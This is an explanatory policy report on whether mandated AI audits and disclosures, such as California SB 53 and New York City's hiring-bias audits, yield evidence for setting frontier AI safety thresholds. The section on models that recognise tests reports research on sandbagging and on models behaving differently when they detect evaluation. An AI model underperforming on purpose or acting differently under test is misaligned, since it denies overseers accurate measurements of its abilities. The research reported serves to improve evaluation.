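# Do mandated AI audits generate the evidence needed to set future safety thresholds?

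## What AI audit mandates and safety thresholds are

AI audit mandates are laws that require a company to examine an AI system, or have an outsider examine it, and record the result. An AI safety threshold is a limit set in advance. When a model, or the risk from it, passes that limit, the developer has to add safeguards, accept closer oversight or stop. Many mandates cover particular products, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the thresholds under debate mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

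California policy links the two subjects. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and asked a group of researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning measures that produce information now so that lawmakers can write better rules later. The legislature then passed SB 53, the first US law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Its supporters expect the documents it requires to inform later limits. If they are right, older audit and reporting laws elsewhere should presumably already be producing some similar evidence.

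### Four kinds of record

A mandated AI audit is a legally required examination of an AI system or of how a company handles it. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to get a bias audit of the tool from an independent auditor. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its public website, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

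The word "audit" covers many different activities. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), which draws partly on experience of conducting New York audits, describes two approaches. In direct assessment, the auditor gets access to the system and tests it. In indirect verification, the company runs its own tests and the auditor judges from the evidence whether the work was good enough. The paper's procedure uses indirect verification, partly because an auditor who has done the testing is poorly placed to judge it impartially. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct assessment may guard better against rubber stamping. Indirect verification also has a drawback for anyone who wants data from an audit, because it yields an opinion about existing measurements and no new ones.

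An impact assessment is a document in which the organisation that builds or uses a system describes the system's likely effects and the planned safeguards. For example, the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer (roughly, one that trains frontier models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue) to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. The developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. The developer writes both summaries and no outsider has to check them, although the published one must state how far outside evaluators took part, and the state attorney general can seek penalties for false statements.

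Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from assessments because an effective audit must end in a definite outcome that readers can act on, such as a pass or a fail, while an assessment can end in just a ranked list of risks.

A conformity file is the technical documentation showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Once the European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk systems take effect, companies that sell such systems, for example software for screening job applications, will have to write one. The company will also check compliance itself for most high-risk systems, though some biometric systems may need an outside certification body. Regulators can demand the file, but the public has no general right to read it. Whether this process counts as auditing depends partly on how the word is defined. Lam and colleagues cite an argument by Mökander and others that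 it should count, even though the Act does not explicitly call it that.

An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that a company files with a public authority. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", such as a death caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days of discovering it. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, so ordinary citizens cannot request copies. The office can pass individual reports to the legislature and must send it a yearly summary with identifying details removed.

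Audits and assessments happen because somebody decides to do them, so they describe a system whether or not anything is wrong with it. An incident report, by contrast, exists only if something went wrong and the company noticed.

### Duties to document and limits to stay under

Most of these instruments rely on a procedural duty, which requires the company to carry out some step and document it. A performance limit instead requires the company to keep a measured quantity below a stated level, or above one for something like seat belt strength.

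Bommasani and colleagues give a clear example of a performance limit from US product law. Any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 and under may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, and laboratories test whether a toy complies. To write such a rule, legislators need a quantity to measure, a test that different laboratories can repeat, and a numerical limit. They can write a procedural duty without any of these, which is a large part of why such duties are attractive when the science is at an early stage.

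SB 53 is mostly procedural. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must say whether it addresses catastrophic risks and, if so, how. If its tests produce an alarming result and it publishes that result in full, it has met its duty to disclose and may proceed as long as its own safety framework permits the next step. By contrast, a toymaker whose laboratory finds 150 parts per million of lead in a toy may not sell it, even if the paperwork is in order.

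The clause about the developer's own framework blurs the distinction somewhat. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that a company may choose its own standards and methods but must then follow them. So if a developer writes a firm limit into its framework, the law makes that limit binding. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

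### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. In frontier AI, the quantity is usually computing power, capability or risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns each a separate role.

A compute threshold is the number of operations used to train a model above which duties apply. SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. The figure is a weak guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model from fewer operations. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to select models for closer study.

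A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published one of the first sets in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the early 2025 wording quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, the policy required a stricter tier of safeguards for any model able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the current rule may differ.

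The key phrase is "significantly help". Help here is measured as uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm that will be tolerated. The standard example is from aviation. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that limit allows about one such failure every 20 years. Some regulators set two thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between two such thresholds, operators in many industries must make it as low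 as is reasonably practicable.

Frontier AI has little that resembles this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that the field mostly uses capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate because nothing ties them to a concrete harm scenario. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise describes existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative or capability-based. OpenAI's framework comes close. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 20% for defining a risk tolerance, because OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition. OpenAI also had not stated what probability of such harm it would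 accept.

Capability thresholds are more practical than risk thresholds because testing a model is easier than estimating risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, use that level to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the underlying risk level.

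SB 53 includes elements of compute, capability and risk thresholds. Legislators set the compute threshold themselves but left capability thresholds to the companies, which must describe how they define and assess them. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk supplies about half of a risk threshold. It specifies a severity (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident) but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", without giving a number.

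### The claim in three premises

A politically mixed group of people expects SB 53 to help fill such gaps. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. People also disagree about how long to wait. Bommasani and colleagues started from this dilemma and proposed disclosure and incident reporting as ways to improve the evidence in the meantime. They describe incident reporting as a first step toward using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. One of their precedents is California's building code, which caps the height of a household stair at 7.5 inches. They credit the code's balance between safety and economic output to "significant trial and error".

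Legislators expressed a similar hope in the findings of SB 53, which refer to "a robust and transparent evidence environment". Singer and Phillips-Robins call the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", though Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, so this endorsement is not independent. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as a way to "build the evidence base needed for future regulation". Even the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the reporting rules produce the information that policymakers need to refine their laws.

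None of these supporters spells out exactly which future rules the evidence would support. Applied to safety thresholds, and stated precisely enough to test, the expectation comes to three premises:

1. The mandates produce records.
2. The records measure what a threshold needs.
3. Rule-makers receive the records in time and use them.

All three conditions have to hold, and each could fail independently. The first depends on companies complying and on someone being able to detect when they don't. If it fails, the remedy is probably enforcement.

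The second is about the content of the audits. Even if every employer in a city filed a flawless audit of its hiring software, the audits would help set a threshold only if they contained evidence relevant to it. A capability threshold requires evidence of what a model enables people to do, while a risk threshold requires evidence of the likelihood and severity of harm. If the audits lack this evidence, more enforcement would not help, because companies would only produce more of the wrong measurements.

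The third concerns how filed information reaches the people who write rules. In California, it will do so through three annual reports to the legislature, first due in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will summarise reports from whistleblowers inside the companies. The Department of Technology will recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which set the compute and revenue thresholds for who has to comply. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the sponsors replaced that power with the Department of Technology's recommendations, so any change now requires a vote of the legislature.

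## What evidence a frontier capability threshold needs

A capability test supplies only part of what is needed to set a threshold. To defend a particular limit, one also has to know how much the model helps a real person cause harm, how many people try, how much damage a successful attempt does, and how much extra damage is acceptable.

### From a test score to a limit

Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to harm, to turn a tolerated level of risk into a capability threshold. The threshold is the level of capability at which, according to the risk model, the risk would become unacceptable.

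Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a formula. For each route to harm, for instance ransomware attacks on small companies, the expected harm in a year is

N × p × h

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The AI model's contribution is this figure with the model minus the same figure without it, added up over all routes. Setting a limit on that contribution takes five inputs:

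| Input | Question | Kind of input | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | What can the model do in a demanding test? | Fact | Tests by the developer or an outside evaluator |
| Uplift | How much more often does a given kind of person succeed with it? | Fact | Trials with human participants, expert estimates |
| Attempts | How many people try in a year? | Fact | Crime statistics, intelligence, incident reports |
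| Severity | How much harm does a success do? | Fact, or a forecast if it has never happened | Past incidents, modelling |
| Tolerated risk | How much extra harm is acceptable? | Value judgement | Legislators, regulators, the public |

Most developers' thresholds use only the first two rows, partly because models are relatively easy to test and partly because nobody has all the information needed to estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities. There have also been few incidents, so risk estimates must rely on modelling and expert judgement. If a release depends on the estimate, the company also has a motive to make it low.

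Using capability as a stand-in for risk has drawbacks, though. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards and attackers present.

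### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. That gives Np = 0.1 expected successes a year, or about one per decade. Suppose also that a regulator will tolerate t = 0.1 extra successes a year from a new model. If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by u, the extra successes come to Np(u − 1). Keeping that at or below t means

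u ≤ 1 + t/(Np)

which here is 1 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. The developer may release a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success, but nothing stronger.

Now suppose that the estimate of 100 attempts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Attempts a year (N) | Expected successes a year without the model (Np) | Permitted uplift (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 |
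| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 |

Suppose an evaluator measures the model's uplift perfectly and gets 1.5. The model is within the limit if 10 or 100 groups attempt an attack, but well outside it if 1,000 do. Even a perfect test of the model is not enough to set the limit, because it doesn't measure the number of attackers.

Only the product of N and p enters the formula, but counting successful attacks is a poor way to estimate it when they are rare. If the true rate is one success per decade and attacks are independent, a ten-year record will show no successes about 37% of the time. That outcome is even more likely if the true rate is one per century, so a regulator could not tell from an empty record whether the permitted uplift is 2 or 11.

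The example also favors the developer because it holds N fixed. If a model makes attacks easier, more people will presumably try them. If attempts rose from 100 to 200 a year, the expected number of successes without any uplift would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, which is the whole allowance. The permitted uplift would then fall to a factor of 1, which means no uplift at all.

Severity matters in the same way. A regulator that sets its limit at 10 extra expected deaths a year can allow 0.1 extra attacks if each kills 100 people, but only 0.01 if each kills 1,000. With 100 attempts, that difference lowers the permitted uplift from 2 to 1.1.

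### Filling in real numbers

Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and the two cases came out very differently.

At least some of the evidence on cyberattacks is quantitative. The starting point is an estimate that cybercrime without AI assistance costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The measure of capability is a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete the attack in any of 10 runs. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

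Putting these together, Anterola and colleagues calculate that open commercial access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from SB 53.

The $68 billion figure is rough because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including how attacks divide among routes and how far restricted access reduces misuse. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, yet about 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where defenders' own AI is probably most useful. The SB 53 figure refers to damage from a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up largely of small crimes. The only conclusion they state firmly is that damage under open access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of baseline estimates.

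The proposed cyber threshold avoids most of this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen safeguards once its model's rate of completing the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero. This counts against the idea that every threshold needs the full chain, because a regulator can set a threshold where a capability first appears without estimating attackers or damage.

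However, the statistical rule needs work. It requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval to exceed zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from triggering the threshold. But with the specified method, a single success in 10 runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which satisfies the rule.

A tripwire also does not specify how strong the safeguards must be. Anterola and colleagues again use expected harm to work this out. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the open-access level to keep expected harm under $1 billion. They treat this as a target for auditors to check, and say auditors would need data on how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and the model's refusals.

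They could not propose a working threshold for biological weapons. There have been effectively no sophisticated attacks in the modern era, nobody has observed the success rate of a full attempt, and the casualties are hypothetical. So all three terms of N × p × h rest on expert judgement, with no record of past attacks to correct them against.

Capability tests help less here too. An attack has several stages and succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chances at three stages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, which multiply to the 1 in 1,000 used above. A model that gives flawless advice on the first stage raises 0.5 to 1 and doubles the overall chance, but further improvement at that stage adds nothing. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests concentrate on planning and parts of the laboratory work, while later stages with the gravest consequences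 have no agreed tests. They add that laboratory automation is weakening some of the physical barriers, so those barriers may become less reassuring.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the difficulty of validating models of AI catastrophe. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophe, and waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose. Modelers can partly check an estimate by seeing whether it changes greatly when one input changes, but a stable estimate can still be wrong.

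### Elicitation and test validity

Even the first input, measured capability, is less certain than a test score makes it look, because the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can give the model better tools or instructions, more attempts, or more computing time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that differences in elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

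Computing time is the easiest of these to quantify. In the simulated network attack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run at 100 million tokens may therefore succeed at a larger budget. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over computing budgets. It also warns that a shared protocol makes results comparable but may not reveal everything a model can do. A regulator that fixes the budget in advance can rank models fairly but still underestimate what an attacker with more money could do with them.

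Weak elicitation biases scores downwards, but setting a threshold requires a cautious estimate of the worst that could plausibly happen. Risk models often have a similar bias. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that many cover only a few scenarios and so give something close to a lower bound. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to correct for this by requiring a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin.

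A separate requirement is validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The best models score 93% on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, but that might not be much evidence of their ability to break into a defended company. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench from their main evidence partly because scores near the ceiling can't separate one strong model from another, a problem that better elicitation would not fix.

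### Models that recognise tests

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which threatens the validity of the results. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family, so later models can probably do better still.

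The main worry for a capability threshold is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to appear below it. In tests of behaviour, a model might act well because it detects signs that it is being tested, or badly because it identifies the scenario as simulated.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. Evidence on that effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others, who found that saying they were in a test made little difference to reasoning models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which artificially raising or lowering models' awareness of tests did change safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change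 varied between models. This variation is arguably worse for an auditor than a consistent bias, which the auditor could subtract.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured. Someone who sees only a final score can't check which kind that was. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test. Under a law that only counted completed audits, this would be a missing audit, though the refusal was probably more informative than a pass would have been.

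### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Uplift and marginal risk are both comparisons, so they need a baseline. Marginal risk is the increase in risk that a model causes over that baseline. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk for harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, and say that thresholds should state it in absolute terms. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

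Developers do not agree on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI's biological threshold compares its models with the tools available in 2021. According to Ziosi and colleagues, other developers use human performance, their own previous models or competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the company to justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

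If a company compares each new model only with its predecessor, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. In the earlier invented example, there were 0.1 successful attacks a year before AI, and the tolerance was 0.1 extra. If each new model adds 0.09 over the one before, every model passes, but after ten models the rate is one successful attack a year, ten times the original rate. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition can make it worse, since each company can cite the others' releases as the new baseline.

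Fixing the baseline at a date before capable AI is better in principle, but it gets harder to apply every year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that people now use AI throughout their ordinary work, so evidence on how attackers perform without it is becoming scarce. Eventually researchers may have to recruit participants and withhold the model from some of them to learn what unaided people can do. A useful record therefore has to at least name its baseline, because a claim of "no significant uplift" means little if readers don't know what the comparison was.

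### The value judgement

The first four inputs are factual, though some may be impossible to measure at present. For example, there is a true answer to how many groups attempted an attack last year. Tolerated risk is a value judgment, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a useful technology justifies 0.1 extra attacks a year.

Even in older industries with good data, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable likelihood ranged from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000, depending on the industry and country. Differences between the activities presumably explain part of that range, but these were established fields with far more accident data than frontier AI has.

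Regulators agree more on the yearly risk of death to an individual, which many cap at 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues suspect this is largely because regulators copied one another.

A regulator can set a risk threshold by studying the risks people already accept, borrowing a limit from another industry or weighing costs against benefits. Each method requires deciding how to trade lives against benefits, how much to make companies spend and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. Shipping regulators, for example, used aviation to work out how much benefit should offset one expected death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. This method would suit AI poorly because revenue may miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

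Somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, because no audit can determine it. An audit can report which level of risk a company chose and whether the company kept to it, and better records can show what a given limit would cost.

### Six tests for a mandated record

Mandated records could still help with the factual inputs. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the incident reports required by the EU AI Act and SB 53 could become an "invaluable resource" for improving their cyber estimates. Whether a given record can help depends on six things.

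1. **Coverage** is the share of the systems or events within a law's subject that its records contain. The FBI received complaints of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, about 3% of the $500 billion global estimate. A threshold based on reported losses alone would start from far too low a baseline.

2. **Validity** here means that the record measures one of the quantities in the chain. A correct figure for something else, such as the number of staff who completed safety training, does not help to set a capability threshold.

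3. **Comparability** means that two records measure the same thing in the same way, so that readers can rank or pool the results. For capability tests this requires at least the same task, computing budget and baseline.

4. **Exposure** is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Twenty incidents in a million conversations and twenty in a billion imply rates a thousand times apart. Aviation can state its limit per flight-hour because airlines count flight-hours, whereas Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers disclose little about usage.

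5. **Access for rule-makers** means that the people who set limits can see the record in enough detail to use it. A yearly total may be enough to reveal a trend, but estimating uplift requires knowing what the model contributed to each incident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that existing incident data often lacks this detail.

6. **Timeliness** means that the record arrives while it still describes the models in use. In the simulated network attack, the best result went from no completions in 15 runs for a model released in November 2025 to 6 in 10 for one released in April 2026. An annual report could miss that entire change.

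## How New York's hiring bias audits are calculated and what they show

New York City's hiring audits are a good first case for these six tests because Local Law 144 prescribes a calculation and requires employers to publish the result. The audits can show whether a public audit mandate produces enough evidence to set a numerical limit in its own field, but they contain no information about frontier models and so can't directly help set a frontier capability threshold. Hiring bias should be one of the easier cases, since employers make many hiring decisions and know how many people applied.

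### From applicant records to an impact ratio

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the method in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor starts with one of these kinds of data:

- Historical data are records of how the tool assessed real applicants.
- Pooled data are historical records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.
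- Test data are anything else. An employer can rely on them only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, and the published summary must explain where they came from.

DCWP left much of the calculation open. Its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the department has set no requirements for statistical significance or test data. Employers that pool their data don't need to be hiring for the same type of job. An employer can restrict the records to one region or period, though the audit should explain why.

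Next, the auditor calculates a rate for each group. If the tool picks people, this is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who move forward. In a sample audit printed in the rule, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the median for the whole sample.

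The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. White applicants have the highest rate in the sample audit, so their ratio is 1, and the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7 = 0.84. The auditor calculates ratios separately for 2 sex categories, 7 race and ethnicity categories, and 14 combinations of the two, such as Asian women, so a complete audit of one tool has 23 ratios. The categories come from a federal form, the EEO-1 report.

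The employer's posted summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. It must also include the number of applicants left out of the calculation because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep the summary online until six months after it last uses the tool.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that this rule excludes some of the groups most vulnerable to bias. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, for example, are about 0.04% of New York's population. The objection is slightly overstated, because the summary must still give the omitted group's size and rate, so a reader can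 calculate the impact ratio.

A more basic flaw is that the rule uses a group's share of the data to determine whether an auditor can omit it, while the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people. In the rule's second sample audit, the auditor has to calculate a ratio for four Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants. An auditor could omit a group of 15,000 from a pool of a million applicants.

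### The four-fifths rule and the absence of a pass mark

The usual standard for judging an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8 in the city's terms) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

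Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, at 0.8 or any other value. DCWP states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In the rule's second sample audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. So the law imposes a procedural duty, much as SB 53 does.

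The federal standards behind these audits may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. A separate EEOC proposed rule (2026) would abolish the EEO-1 report. Neither step would repeal the city's law, but if New York had to write its own categories, later audits might be hard to compare with earlier ones.

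### Why the median can hide a gap

For tools that score applicants, the city's metric works as if every employer advanced the top half of applicants, but an employer might interview only the top 5%. Two groups can have the same chance of reaching the top half and very different chances of reaching the top 5%.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, demonstrate this with simple distributions. In one of their examples, two groups both average 50 points, but group A's scores cluster near the average while group B's are spread out. With standard deviations of 6 and 14 points, a normal distribution gives these results:

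| Score needed to advance | Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80 (group B) |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 (group A) |

A city audit would report a ratio of 1 for both groups. But if the employer's cut-off is 60, members of group A are only a fifth as likely to pass as members of group B. If the cut-off is 40, group B is at a disadvantage instead.

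This also happens with real data, though less dramatically. Filippi and colleagues examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company that advanced candidates who scored 50 out of 100. Using sex and ethnicity data for 77,460 candidates, they made 20 comparisons between the city's median-based metric and the company's actual cut-off. In four comparisons, the two methods gave results on different sides of 0.8. In three of those, at least one group fell below 0.8 under the actual cut-off but not under the median.

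They propose two alternatives: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Either would catch the example above. However, unless the auditor knows roughly how many applicants will advance, both give cut-offs that no employer would use the same weight as realistic ones. Where an employer has a fixed cut-off, measuring the gap there seems simpler.

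Filippi and colleagues work at Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they have a commercial interest in what the law requires. DCWP's first draft compared groups' average scores, and its second draft switched to the median. Holistic AI warned in a January 2023 comment, published on the department's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that the new metric could fail when scores cluster around two separate points. The final rule in April kept the median.

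### What 116 published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the results. The researchers came from three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. They tried to collect every audit published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024.

The audits were hard to find because the city keeps no public collection of them. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They also searched for phrases that recurred in earlier audits, and compared their list with those of other researchers. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool used for one position as one audit. The reports covered tools from 22 vendors,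 and the researchers identified 11 auditing firms. Nobody knows what share of the required audits this is, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools.

Some employers and auditors posted their new annual audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers saved permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had preserved it properly, so they had to drop it.

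About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a Python function that returns random numbers. Any gap between groups was therefore due to chance, so the audit couldn't distinguish a fair tool from a heavily biased one. In another case, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

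Another example is the 2024 audit of HackerRank's software for detecting plagiarism in coding tests. The audit used inferred sex and race labels because applicants had not supplied their own, and the auditor noted that this probably made the labels "test data". The auditor still concluded that the results met its criteria, although DCWP's guidance bars inferred demographic data from bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues left this tool out of their analysis of impact ratios because a plagiarism detector "selects" the people it flags for suspected cheating, so a high selection rate is bad for a group.

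Historical data had problems too. Several employers published identical applicant numbers and ratios for the same tool, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". They think the audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on some of the same analyses. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data across employers could explain them, in which case the employers may have done nothing wrong. But a regulator who counted four employers' reports as four independent measurements would overstate the evidence, and a job applicant couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

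Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together. When the researchers treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of these low-ratio sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The remaining 59% had no clear pattern.

More than half of the audits (54%) had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits were DCI's work on HireVue tools for the same four employers, and DCI's way of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. One other audit appears to have used the highest rate among groups above the 2% cut-off, so a smaller group with a higher rate had a ratio above 1. The 54% figure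 therefore mostly reflects one auditor's methods. Still, a ratio of 0.85 in one audit may not measure the same thing as 0.85 in another.

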